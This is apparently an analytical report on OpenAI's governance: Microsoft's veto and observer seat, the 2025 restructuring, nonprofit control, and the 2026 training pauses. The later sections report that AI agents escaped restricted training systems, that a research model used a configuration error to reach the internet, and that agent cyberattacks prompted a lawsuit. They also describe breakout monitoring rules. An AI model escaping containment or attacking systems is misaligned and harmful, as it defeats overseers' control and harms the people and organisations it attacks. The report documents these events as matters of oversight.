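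The directors discussed another way out, a merger with Anthropic that would have made its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering". Anthropic initially responded with "excitement", according to Sutskever's deposition as reported by Drew in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, but the merger did not happen. If the 2023 agreements kept Microsoft's 2019 right to approve mergers, the directors would have needed consent from Microsoft, which was offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

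### A board short of information

The reasons for the firing, and much of the failure to explain it, came from inside OpenAI. Toner said there was "no one cause" and described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. The directors also worried that he had not been open about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund.

The best-documented example is ChatGPT's launch, which Toner and McCauley learned about from social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting the mission. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release itself.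 This may have been reasonable for a minor product, but the directors had no independent way to judge a product's importance.

No term of Microsoft's agreements caused this. The nonprofit had no staff of its own, and its directors relied on OpenAI's executives for information. The partnership with Microsoft gave the directors more they needed to know, as the test in India showed, but Altman could have told them about the test.

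The board's lack of information also weakened the firing. The directors relied on Sutskever for their case. At their request, he wrote a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of his evidence came from Murati, and he later conceded that some of what he had believed was second-hand. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. The directors did not hear from Altman or Brockman before voting, according to Field and Lopatto.

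Secrecy protected the vote but left the board with few allies afterwards. If the directors had spent a week preparing the senior staff and Microsoft, Altman would probably have found out and organised opposition sooner. Because they did not do this, the first detailed explanations that employees heard came from people who wanted him back. Sutskever said the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A more experienced board might have commissioned an outside investigation first, so that it had findings to publish when it fired Altman.

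This evidence supports Microsoft's claim that it was reacting to a crisis it had not created. It does not show how a well-prepared board would have fared. Better evidence from the directors might have kept much of the staff on their side, but Microsoft could still have hired those who left.

### The observer seat

Microsoft wanted more warning of any future decision like Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 29 November 2023) relayed reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors. In December, Microsoft instead obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024) reports that Microsoft had pushed for the position after the dismissal.

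An observer can normally attend meetings and read board papers but cannot vote. Microsoft could not have used the observer role to block a second dismissal, but the directors would have found it much harder to surprise the company. The nonprofit's board also lost privacy, because directors who wanted to discuss whether Microsoft was handling a model safely, or whether to find another supplier, might have had to do so in front of Microsoft's representative unless they could ask the observer to leave.

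Microsoft gave up its board observer role in July 2024. In its letter, it cited "significant progress" at OpenAI over the previous eight months and said it no longer thought the role necessary. ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat* linked the decision to growing antitrust scrutiny of AI partnerships. Both reasons are plausible. The CMA had been investigating Microsoft's influence over OpenAI since December, which made a seat in the boardroom awkward to justify.

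### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because it thought Microsoft's part in Altman's return might show that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. UK merger law recognises three levels of power over a company. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect the company's policy significantly. The next is "de facto control", the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is legal control. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, which was too long ago for the CMA to review. The CMA could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control.

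In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. It found a "high level of material influence" and described Microsoft in November 2023 as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement of Altman's firing and hardly any direct contact with the directors that week. OpenAI's staff and executives also put pressure on the board.

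Early in the CMA's investigation, OpenAI said that Microsoft could neither control it nor materially influence it. In September 2024, it instead submitted that Microsoft had power over five "critical inputs", and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. The CMA redacted the details. OpenAI had a reason to stress its dependence by then, because it was trying to loosen its computing terms and preparing to restructure. It also had a reason to play down that dependence earlier, when regulators were asking whether it was still independent.

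The CMA's decision is good evidence that Microsoft did not run OpenAI, but weaker evidence of how independent the nonprofit was. It concerned Microsoft's position in March 2025 and relied partly on changes since the crisis, including the arrival of new outside investors and the end, six weeks before the decision, of Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new computing capacity. The CMA did not decide whether Microsoft had control for part of 2023.

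The legal test was also about commercial policy. Under UK law, a company that can veto a partner's plans has influence, but it has control only if it can determine those plans. For a charity that may need to pause work or change partners, a veto could be as serious as control. The CMA did find that OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests, for instance by seeking new investors and other sources of computing. Those moves made OpenAI bigger, and it is still unknown whether it could have defied Microsoft to slow down.

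TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure on regulators to promote growth had affected the outcome. The regulator's decision includes much evidence unfavourable to Microsoft, which makes a whitewash less likely, but so much of that evidence is blacked out that outsiders cannot check whether it would have supported a finding of control.

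### The records that would help

The minutes and messages of the four remaining directors from 18 to 21 November would show what they feared most. If they were mainly worried about losing the staff, the agreements with Microsoft played a minor part. If they also discussed losing computing power or Microsoft's next payment, the contracts influenced them more than the released messages suggest. The CMA mentions a very small number of direct contacts between one Microsoft executive and one director, and the contents of those contacts would be especially useful.

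The 2023 agreement should show whether Microsoft had promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff, as companies that work closely together often do. If it had, the directors had a legal argument against the job offer but apparently did not use it in public. Otherwise, the nonprofit had signed a partnership that put Microsoft's engineers alongside its own researchers and left Microsoft free to hire all of those researchers.

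## Could the nonprofit change the company's structure without Microsoft's consent?

Before October 2025, the nonprofit almost certainly could not change the company's structure without Microsoft's consent. Under the 2019 partnership terms, investors had to approve any restructuring, merger or dissolution of the for-profit, and Microsoft had contributed so much of the money that its vote decided the outcome. Microsoft is known to have used this power only once, in 2025, when it bargained over the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. The nonprofit kept control of the for-profit mainly because the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for it.

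Outsiders know about Microsoft's power from court exhibits and testimony. The evidence on the power the nonprofit kept is better, because California published its agreement with OpenAI.

### A veto without a board seat

OpenAI's June 2019 memo listed changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution as Major Decisions. According to GeekWire, each needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of total contributions.

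On those figures, the other investors together had put in about $176 million. If the nonprofit and every other investor had wanted a merger, they would have had only 15 percent of the votes and would still have needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft's consent alone would have met the requirement, even though the rule was written to protect investors as a group.

Microsoft's veto was narrower than a board seat but stronger on the decisions it covered. A director can vote on everything that comes before the board but can be outvoted. Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board, as its executive Michael Wetter testified, but its refusal was final on the listed decisions. It could only refuse, and nothing in the reported terms let it propose a merger or force one through.

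The reported list of decisions that needed Microsoft's consent does not include pausing training, withholding a model, changing supplier or dismissing the chief executive, though other contracts affected some of these. It does include two steps that the Charter might require, merging the for-profit and dissolving it. The nonprofit could stop competing with a safer project without asking Microsoft, but it needed consent to merge the for-profit into that project. If the directors had chosen to let OpenAI collapse in November 2023, they would also have needed Microsoft's approval to dissolve the for-profit formally.

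GeekWire is the only source for the 85 percent figure. No later figure is public, and the percentage may have changed a great deal. By September 2025 Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion, while newer investors had the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if the restructuring failed. If the newer money had counted, Microsoft would have held only about 30 percent of the votes and lost its veto. Wetter testified that the approval rights covered the 2025 restructuring, which suggests either that the newer money did not count, perhaps because investors could still reclaim it, or that the companies had changed the formula.

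### From the December plan to the October closing

OpenAI announced its restructuring plan, which it called "Project Watershed" internally, on 27 December 2024. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. This would have ended the nonprofit's control, a change Altman had proposed to Microsoft almost three years earlier.

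Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review on 9 October in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under state law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. She also worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

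On 5 May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had an interest in taking the credit, but Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, also wrote that it had made several changes because of those discussions. None of the evidence released so far shows Microsoft trying to preserve or end the nonprofit's control.

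The May plan still removed the profit caps. Altman argued that caps had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many successful AI companies. Not For Private Gain objected that the new company's directors would no longer have to put the mission first. The final terms required this only for decisions about safety and security.

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a memorandum on 11 September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to agree on final terms. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) describes the memorandum as non-binding and promises the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion. California signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October. The next day, Delaware announced that it would not object, Microsoft declared its support, and the deal closed.

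### How Microsoft's consent became so valuable

While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, it was raising money from a group led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company. The investors would pay in full only if the restructuring closed by the end of 2025, and it could not close without Microsoft's consent. According to Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, SoftBank still had $22.5 billion to invest.

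OpenAI's management had accepted the new investors' deadline, although its own 2019 memo listed structural changes among the decisions Microsoft could block. Microsoft therefore gained leverage with every week that passed. It also had a lot to lose, since its profits from OpenAI depended on the company having money to spend. A threat to refuse outright would have been hard to believe, but Microsoft could credibly hold out for better terms.

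People also disagree about whether OpenAI needed to restructure to raise money. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that capping returns at 100 times the investment does little to deter investors. Obsolete reports both views. Zingales's argument is strong for OpenAI's first investors but weaker for later ones, whose caps were much lower.

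Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Because Microsoft was swapping a capped claim for shares, a lower valuation of OpenAI would justify a bigger stake. Microsoft's target of $92 billion was about half of $177 billion but only about a quarter of $353 billion. These fractions are rough because they leave out the order in which investors would be paid and the yearly increases in Microsoft's target. The companies settled on a 32.5 percent stake for Microsoft.

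New investors' shares then reduced Microsoft's stake to about 27 percent. At the $500 billion valuation those investors accepted, the stake was worth $135 billion on paper, already more than Microsoft's $92 billion target. The table lists the main exchanges.

| Party | Gained | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of the company, with no cap on its value; rights to models through 2032, including those made after AGI; $250 billion of Azure sales | Its capped claim; its right of first refusal on computing; apparently its veto over Major Decisions |
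| The nonprofit | 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion; a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | All profits above the caps; direct management of the for-profit |
| The for-profit | SoftBank's remaining money; ordinary shares that it could eventually sell to the public; more freedom to buy computing elsewhere | A further $250 billion in promised spending |

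### Was 26 percent a fair price for the nonprofit?

The nonprofit previously held a direct claim of about 2 percent and the right to everything left after investors reached their caps. Whether its 26 percent stake is worth more than those rights depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. The table compares the stake with what the nonprofit would have received under the 2023 terms, using figures from the trial.

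| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit under the 2023 terms | Nonprofit with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $72 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $260 billion |

The two arrangements break even at about $360 billion. Below that, the nonprofit is better off with shares, and above it, the old terms were worth increasingly more. The middle column's figures are somewhat too high because they leave out later investors and the yearly increases in their targets. Even after four years of those increases, the nonprofit would have received about $440 billion from a $1 trillion payout.

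thezvi compares the deal to a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half. The comparison fits a future in which OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is what its leaders expected. In a more modest future the nonprofit made a good trade, since it swapped a claim that might have paid almost nothing for shares. Its right to extra shares might recover some of the loss at the top, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it would receive.

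The nonprofit is richer on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and $167 billion at the end, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more.

OpenAI's directors approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice. In its agreement, California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, rather than vouching for the price.

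### Minority shareholder, or still in control?

GeekWire describes the nonprofit after the deal as "a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled". OpenAI maintains that the nonprofit "continues to control" the company. The documents partly support both descriptions.

The nonprofit's control does not depend on the size of the stake, which GeekWire reports correctly. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the nonprofit special "Class N" shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the for-profit's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up these shares.

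The nonprofit's power to remove directors is less exclusive than its power to appoint them. Obsolete reported that only the nonprofit could remove directors, but the California agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the for-profit's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

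If votes are proportional to stakes at the closing, investors could not remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes without Microsoft, because the others together held only 47 percent. Microsoft would need almost all of the others' votes to do it. Microsoft therefore kept a possible role in removing a director, though a much smaller one than its old veto.

The for-profit also needs the nonprofit's written consent to alter its mission, sell material assets, agree to most kinds of takeover, create new shares that vote on directors, or make changes that particularly harm the Class N shares. The nonprofit now has the power to block a merger, which Microsoft held before the restructuring.

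However, this list does not include selling ordinary shares, promising $250 billion to a cloud supplier or revising the agreement with Microsoft. The for-profit's board makes those decisions and may weigh shareholders' interests. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the for-profit, and the Charter came before investors' returns in every decision. OpenAI's claim of control is therefore accurate about who sits on the for-profit's board but overstates the nonprofit's part in running the company.

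### What the attorneys general secured

The nonprofit's strongest remaining power is over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can stop its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The for-profit must give the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those matters, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

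The strongest committee power listed in the published terms is halting a release. The committee's approval right might also let it stop the training of a new model, but this depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. A board document from September 2024 details the committee's powers, but it is not public either.

Kolter, the committee's chair, said at the trial that two delays came from formal requests and that others followed when the committee asked for more information. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. The Not For Private Gain review of September 2026 found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor described the nonprofit at the trial as "a grantmaking organization" and the for-profit as the part of OpenAI that "ensures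 safety", which is hard to reconcile with the agreements he had recently helped to negotiate.

The two boards share most of their directors. At the closing, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also served on the for-profit's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described this control with the word "nominally". Weissman goes too far, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though it couldn't make the decision last. But a nonprofit director who wants to vote against the company's interests is usually a director of the company too.

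The attorneys general asked for a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had left the company in 2021. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that he also joined the safety committee. By then, two of the nonprofit's eleven directors were not on the for-profit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI that accepts that his appointment met the requirement. Delaware required only that there be two such directors. California's condition refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which, read literally, meant that someone already on the board in October 2025 should leave the for-profit's board. Given his views, Christiano may well be more useful to the nonprofit than an existing director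 who made that change would have been.

New bylaws also made it harder to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) cites an analysis by Schizer, Musk's expert witness, that dismissal now requires the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit's directors who are not employees. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. If the for-profit's board consists of the nine directors who sit on both boards, three of the eight who are not employees could block Altman's dismissal. The nonprofit could get around this by first replacing for-profit directors, but that would take longer and give staff and investors time to organise.

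*Not For Private Gain* argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the company, their power over appointments mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The restructuring may therefore have made OpenAI's leadership more independent of Microsoft without making the nonprofit more independent of that leadership.

The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction of its special rights. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the nonprofit and the for-profit in November 2026 over cyberattacks by OpenAI's AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which no court has yet tested. The lawsuit shows that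 California is willing to sue OpenAI, but it may not lead to a ruling on the 2025 conditions.

### Did the veto limit the mission or only management's plan?

In 2025 Microsoft's veto mostly limited management's plan to change the company's structure, the first version of which would have weakened the nonprofit. A board that wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge could leave the structure alone without Microsoft's permission. If Microsoft had refused the change, the nonprofit would have kept its old powers, though OpenAI might have lost SoftBank's money.

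The nonprofit still gave up some of its claim to AGI in the deal that secured Microsoft's consent. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", but in October 2025 Microsoft obtained rights to models made after AGI. Microsoft might have won these rights in an ordinary renegotiation, and its existing rights may already have run to 2030, so its veto was probably not the only reason it got them. But OpenAI was short of time and needed Microsoft's signature, which probably made it harder to protect the nonprofit's claim.

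Microsoft's veto would have directly limited the mission if the nonprofit had wanted to merge with a safer project, close the for-profit, or move its staff and technology back into the charity. No board is known to have asked Microsoft to approve any of these. The veto was a problem for a charity because Microsoft would decide based on its own interests and had no duty to consider the mission.

A merger for safety reasons would still be difficult under the new structure. The for-profit's directors and the nonprofit would both have to approve it, and Delaware law normally requires a majority of shareholders to vote for it. Microsoft could not block that vote alone with its 27 percent, but it could together with the other investors. California requires the for-profit to publish the Charter, which contains the promise to help a safer project. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the promise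 is not in the company's certificate of incorporation and so does not legally bind the company.

### The documents that would settle it

The Major Decisions clause in each version of the partnership agreement would show how long Microsoft kept its majority, whether it could refuse consent for any reason, and whether the nonprofit could override it for the sake of the mission. Drafts of the September 2025 memorandum would help separate what Microsoft demanded for its consent from what it would have received anyway.

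The full agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI is the most useful document for the period since October 2025. If it gives Microsoft a say over a future merger or restructuring, part of the old veto has survived in a different form. The contract between the for-profit and the safety committee would show whether the committee can stop training as well as releases. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the committee's powers will continue after the sale.

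## What OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training and also held back a new model. Its April 2026 agreement with Microsoft was in force throughout, so the current terms evidently allow short pauses. The pauses are much weaker evidence about the nonprofit's independence, because nobody has said publicly whether its board was involved in these decisions.

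### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI paused training because its AI agents had escaped from the restricted systems where it trained and tested them, and because it feared that its next model, Astra, had become dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

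The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause seems to have been broad, because OpenAI also had to restart internal use of its most advanced models. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In September it also decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

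OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. But Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August hold, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". In its policy newsletter on the pause, OpenAI also announced that it was joining a data-centre project in Ohio of about eight gigawatts, four times the capacity it had planned to use on Amazon's chips.

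OpenAI also kept launching products. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's most capable widely available model so far. OpenAI launched it with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether that counted as a declaration under the AGI clause. But the clause had been removed four months before the launch, and the phrase had no known effect on Microsoft's rights.

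The August pause may have been too short. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, which led to the September pause. There is no evidence that commercial pressure hurried the restart, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, expected "market pressures" to affect how long such pauses last (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

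### Who decided?

No public source says whether management, the safety committee or the nonprofit's board ordered the pauses. OpenAI used "we" throughout its posts of 18 August and 1 September and did not mention the board, the committee or Microsoft. Altman also wrote "We have paused some frontier RL training" in an X post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

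OpenAI's management most likely made the decision to pause training in August. Altman announced the pause and told the press that it was a response to research findings of "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that models did things their developers did not intend, according to Techmeme's summary of an interview he gave to TIME. The staff who assess the most severe risks report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August, its safety, security and research teams get an urgent alert when a model seems to have broken out of its limits. They are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real breach within 30 minutes.

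OpenAI's managers also had their own reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Freedman thought more researchers would have followed without a pause. The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for models with dangerous abilities, requires stronger safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. The pause was therefore less voluntary than it looked. However, OpenAI wrote that policy itself and said in August that it was rewriting it.

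The safety committee may have played a part in the pauses that outsiders can't see. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gained "full observation rights" at the for-profit's board meetings and access to the information that board receives about safety decisions. He therefore probably knew about the pauses, and his committee had the power to halt a release such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's silence about the committee is not strong evidence that it did nothing, because OpenAI also doesn't seem to have publicised the committee's two earlier formal requests for delays, which came out at Musk's trial.

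The published terms leave unclear whether the committee's powers cover training or only releases. If the committee did order a halt in training, that would mean the nonprofit can in practice stop the activity that the Charter is most concerned with. If management decided alone, the pauses show only that OpenAI's executives can slow down when they want to, not that the nonprofit could make a reluctant chief executive do so.

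Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She also argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI paused by choice. The nonprofit's directors and management have had no known dispute over safety since November 2023.

### Was Microsoft affected?

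No public report describes Microsoft objecting to the pauses, agreeing to them or being consulted. By contrast, a White House official said OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Microsoft must have learned of at least some of the delays, since OpenAI's products normally launch first on Azure and Microsoft plans its own products around them. The two companies may have discussed the pauses privately, and if Microsoft had a contractual right to object, it might have chosen not to use it.

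Microsoft had little reason to complain about the pauses, because its income from OpenAI still rose. The $10 billion that Infobae reported for the quarter to September 2026 was about two-thirds more than the average of about $6 billion a quarter in the year to June. The August pause and the 11 days in September took up 25 of the quarter's 92 days. Microsoft might have earned more without them, but any loss was too small to stop the growth.

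This is what one would expect from the known contract terms. OpenAI's customers kept using ChatGPT and the API, so Microsoft kept collecting its share of the sales, and OpenAI kept paying for the computers that served those customers. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it checked, so whoever supplied those computers would have earned more.

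Microsoft also had reasons to want the pauses. It owned about 24 percent of OpenAI, and another attack by OpenAI's agents could have reduced OpenAI's value and damaged Microsoft's reputation with its customers. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI could slow down when its largest outside shareholder probably did not object. Nothing in 2026 tested the nonprofit's independence when Microsoft did object, which is when it would matter most.

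Anthropic's largest early cloud commitments were to Amazon and Google, not Microsoft. In mid-August it said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, but Fortune reported that it had also paused some training by early September. Two laboratories with different main suppliers made similar decisions within a few weeks, which suggests that the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had little to do with whether either company could manage a short pause.

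### The postponed share sale

On 12 September 2026, when asked when OpenAI would sell shares to the public, Altman said "I would say not 2026" and cited the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). *OpenAI will not go public this year* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes the interview more fully. In it, Altman added that the safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI did not feel under pressure to do so. If he was right, OpenAI gave up or delayed a very large sum of money for the sake of safety, and investors did not stop it.

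But OpenAI had been considering a delay to its IPO before the summer's incidents. In June, when the stock market was volatile, the New York Times reported that the company might wait until 2027 (Business Today, *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date (Financial Express, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, 2026). In *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026), analysts at the financial data company PitchBook had already called a listing in late 2026 unrealistic because OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets. Safety may have settled the matter, but OpenAI probably gave up less by postponing than Altman's account implies.

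OpenAI could afford to wait because it had raised $122 billion in March, which Friar said "gives us flexibility". But an investor quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* said that OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and needed public markets to fund its losses. The delay could also hold up money from Amazon, since part of its investment reportedly depended on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Neither of these pressures comes from the agreements with Microsoft.

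OpenAI's March funding makes it hard to judge the older agreements from the pauses. A two-week halt in 2023 would probably not have broken any known contract term either, but OpenAI would have had to explain it to Microsoft, the one company that both funded it and supplied its computers. By August 2026 OpenAI had looser contract terms, several computing suppliers and far more cash. All three changed at about the same time, so the pauses don't show which mattered most.

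### Two weeks and two years

A two-year halt would affect almost every remaining term of the partnership. The table compares it with a two-week pause under the current terms. It assumes that the longer halt began in October 2026 and that OpenAI must spend its promised $250 billion on Azure evenly over five to ten years. The companies have not published the real spending schedule.

| | Two-week pause in some training | Two-year halt in training new models |
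|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Almost unchanged, because existing products stay on sale | Likely to fall as customers move to better models; the halt would cover nearly half of the time left until payments end in 2030 |
| Azure purchases | $1 billion to $2 billion falls due, and OpenAI can easily use or postpone it | $50 billion to $100 billion falls due, and OpenAI would need enough customers to use it |
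| Microsoft's licence | Microsoft waits slightly longer for the next model | Microsoft gets no new models for about a third of the time left until the licence ends in 2032 |
| OpenAI's funding | Existing money covers it | OpenAI may need new investors while it falls behind its rivals |

No known contract term would prohibit the longer halt, and OpenAI could keep paying Microsoft a share of its sales. But it would have trouble using the computing it had already promised to buy, because it would be unlikely to find two years' worth of extra demand for aging models. Its obligations to other suppliers would add to the problem. PitchBook put OpenAI's total infrastructure obligations at $1.15 trillion, well above the $600 billion OpenAI now plans to spend by 2030, perhaps because the larger figure predates the cut in planned spending or includes spending after 2030.

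OpenAI might have enough cash to get through a two-year halt in training. Windows Central reported that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2025. At that rate, it would lose $92 billion in two years, less than it raised in March. This is a rough guide at best, since an accounting loss isn't the same as cash spent and OpenAI's costs have probably grown. A halt would cut training costs, but it would also hurt sales, and researchers who wanted to build new models might leave for companies that were still building them.

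In a long pause, competition would probably become a problem before the contracts did. Customers would hardly notice a two-week delay, but over two years rivals could release several generations of better models. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but weakened that promise in February 2026. Altman told Fortune in September that the leading companies might be close to an agreement to slow down together. If they kept such an agreement, OpenAI would lose fewer customers during a long pause, though Microsoft would have fewer other buyers for its spare computers.

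OpenAI did not try to withdraw a product already on sale in 2026, which would have been a different kind of test. GPT-6.1 Astra had never gone on general sale, so OpenAI gave up future sales by holding it back but took nothing away from paying customers. If OpenAI withdrew a model that businesses relied on, it would lose the income at once, and Microsoft would lose its one-fifth share of those sales. Microsoft might still be able to sell its own copy of the model through Azure without owing OpenAI a share of the proceeds.
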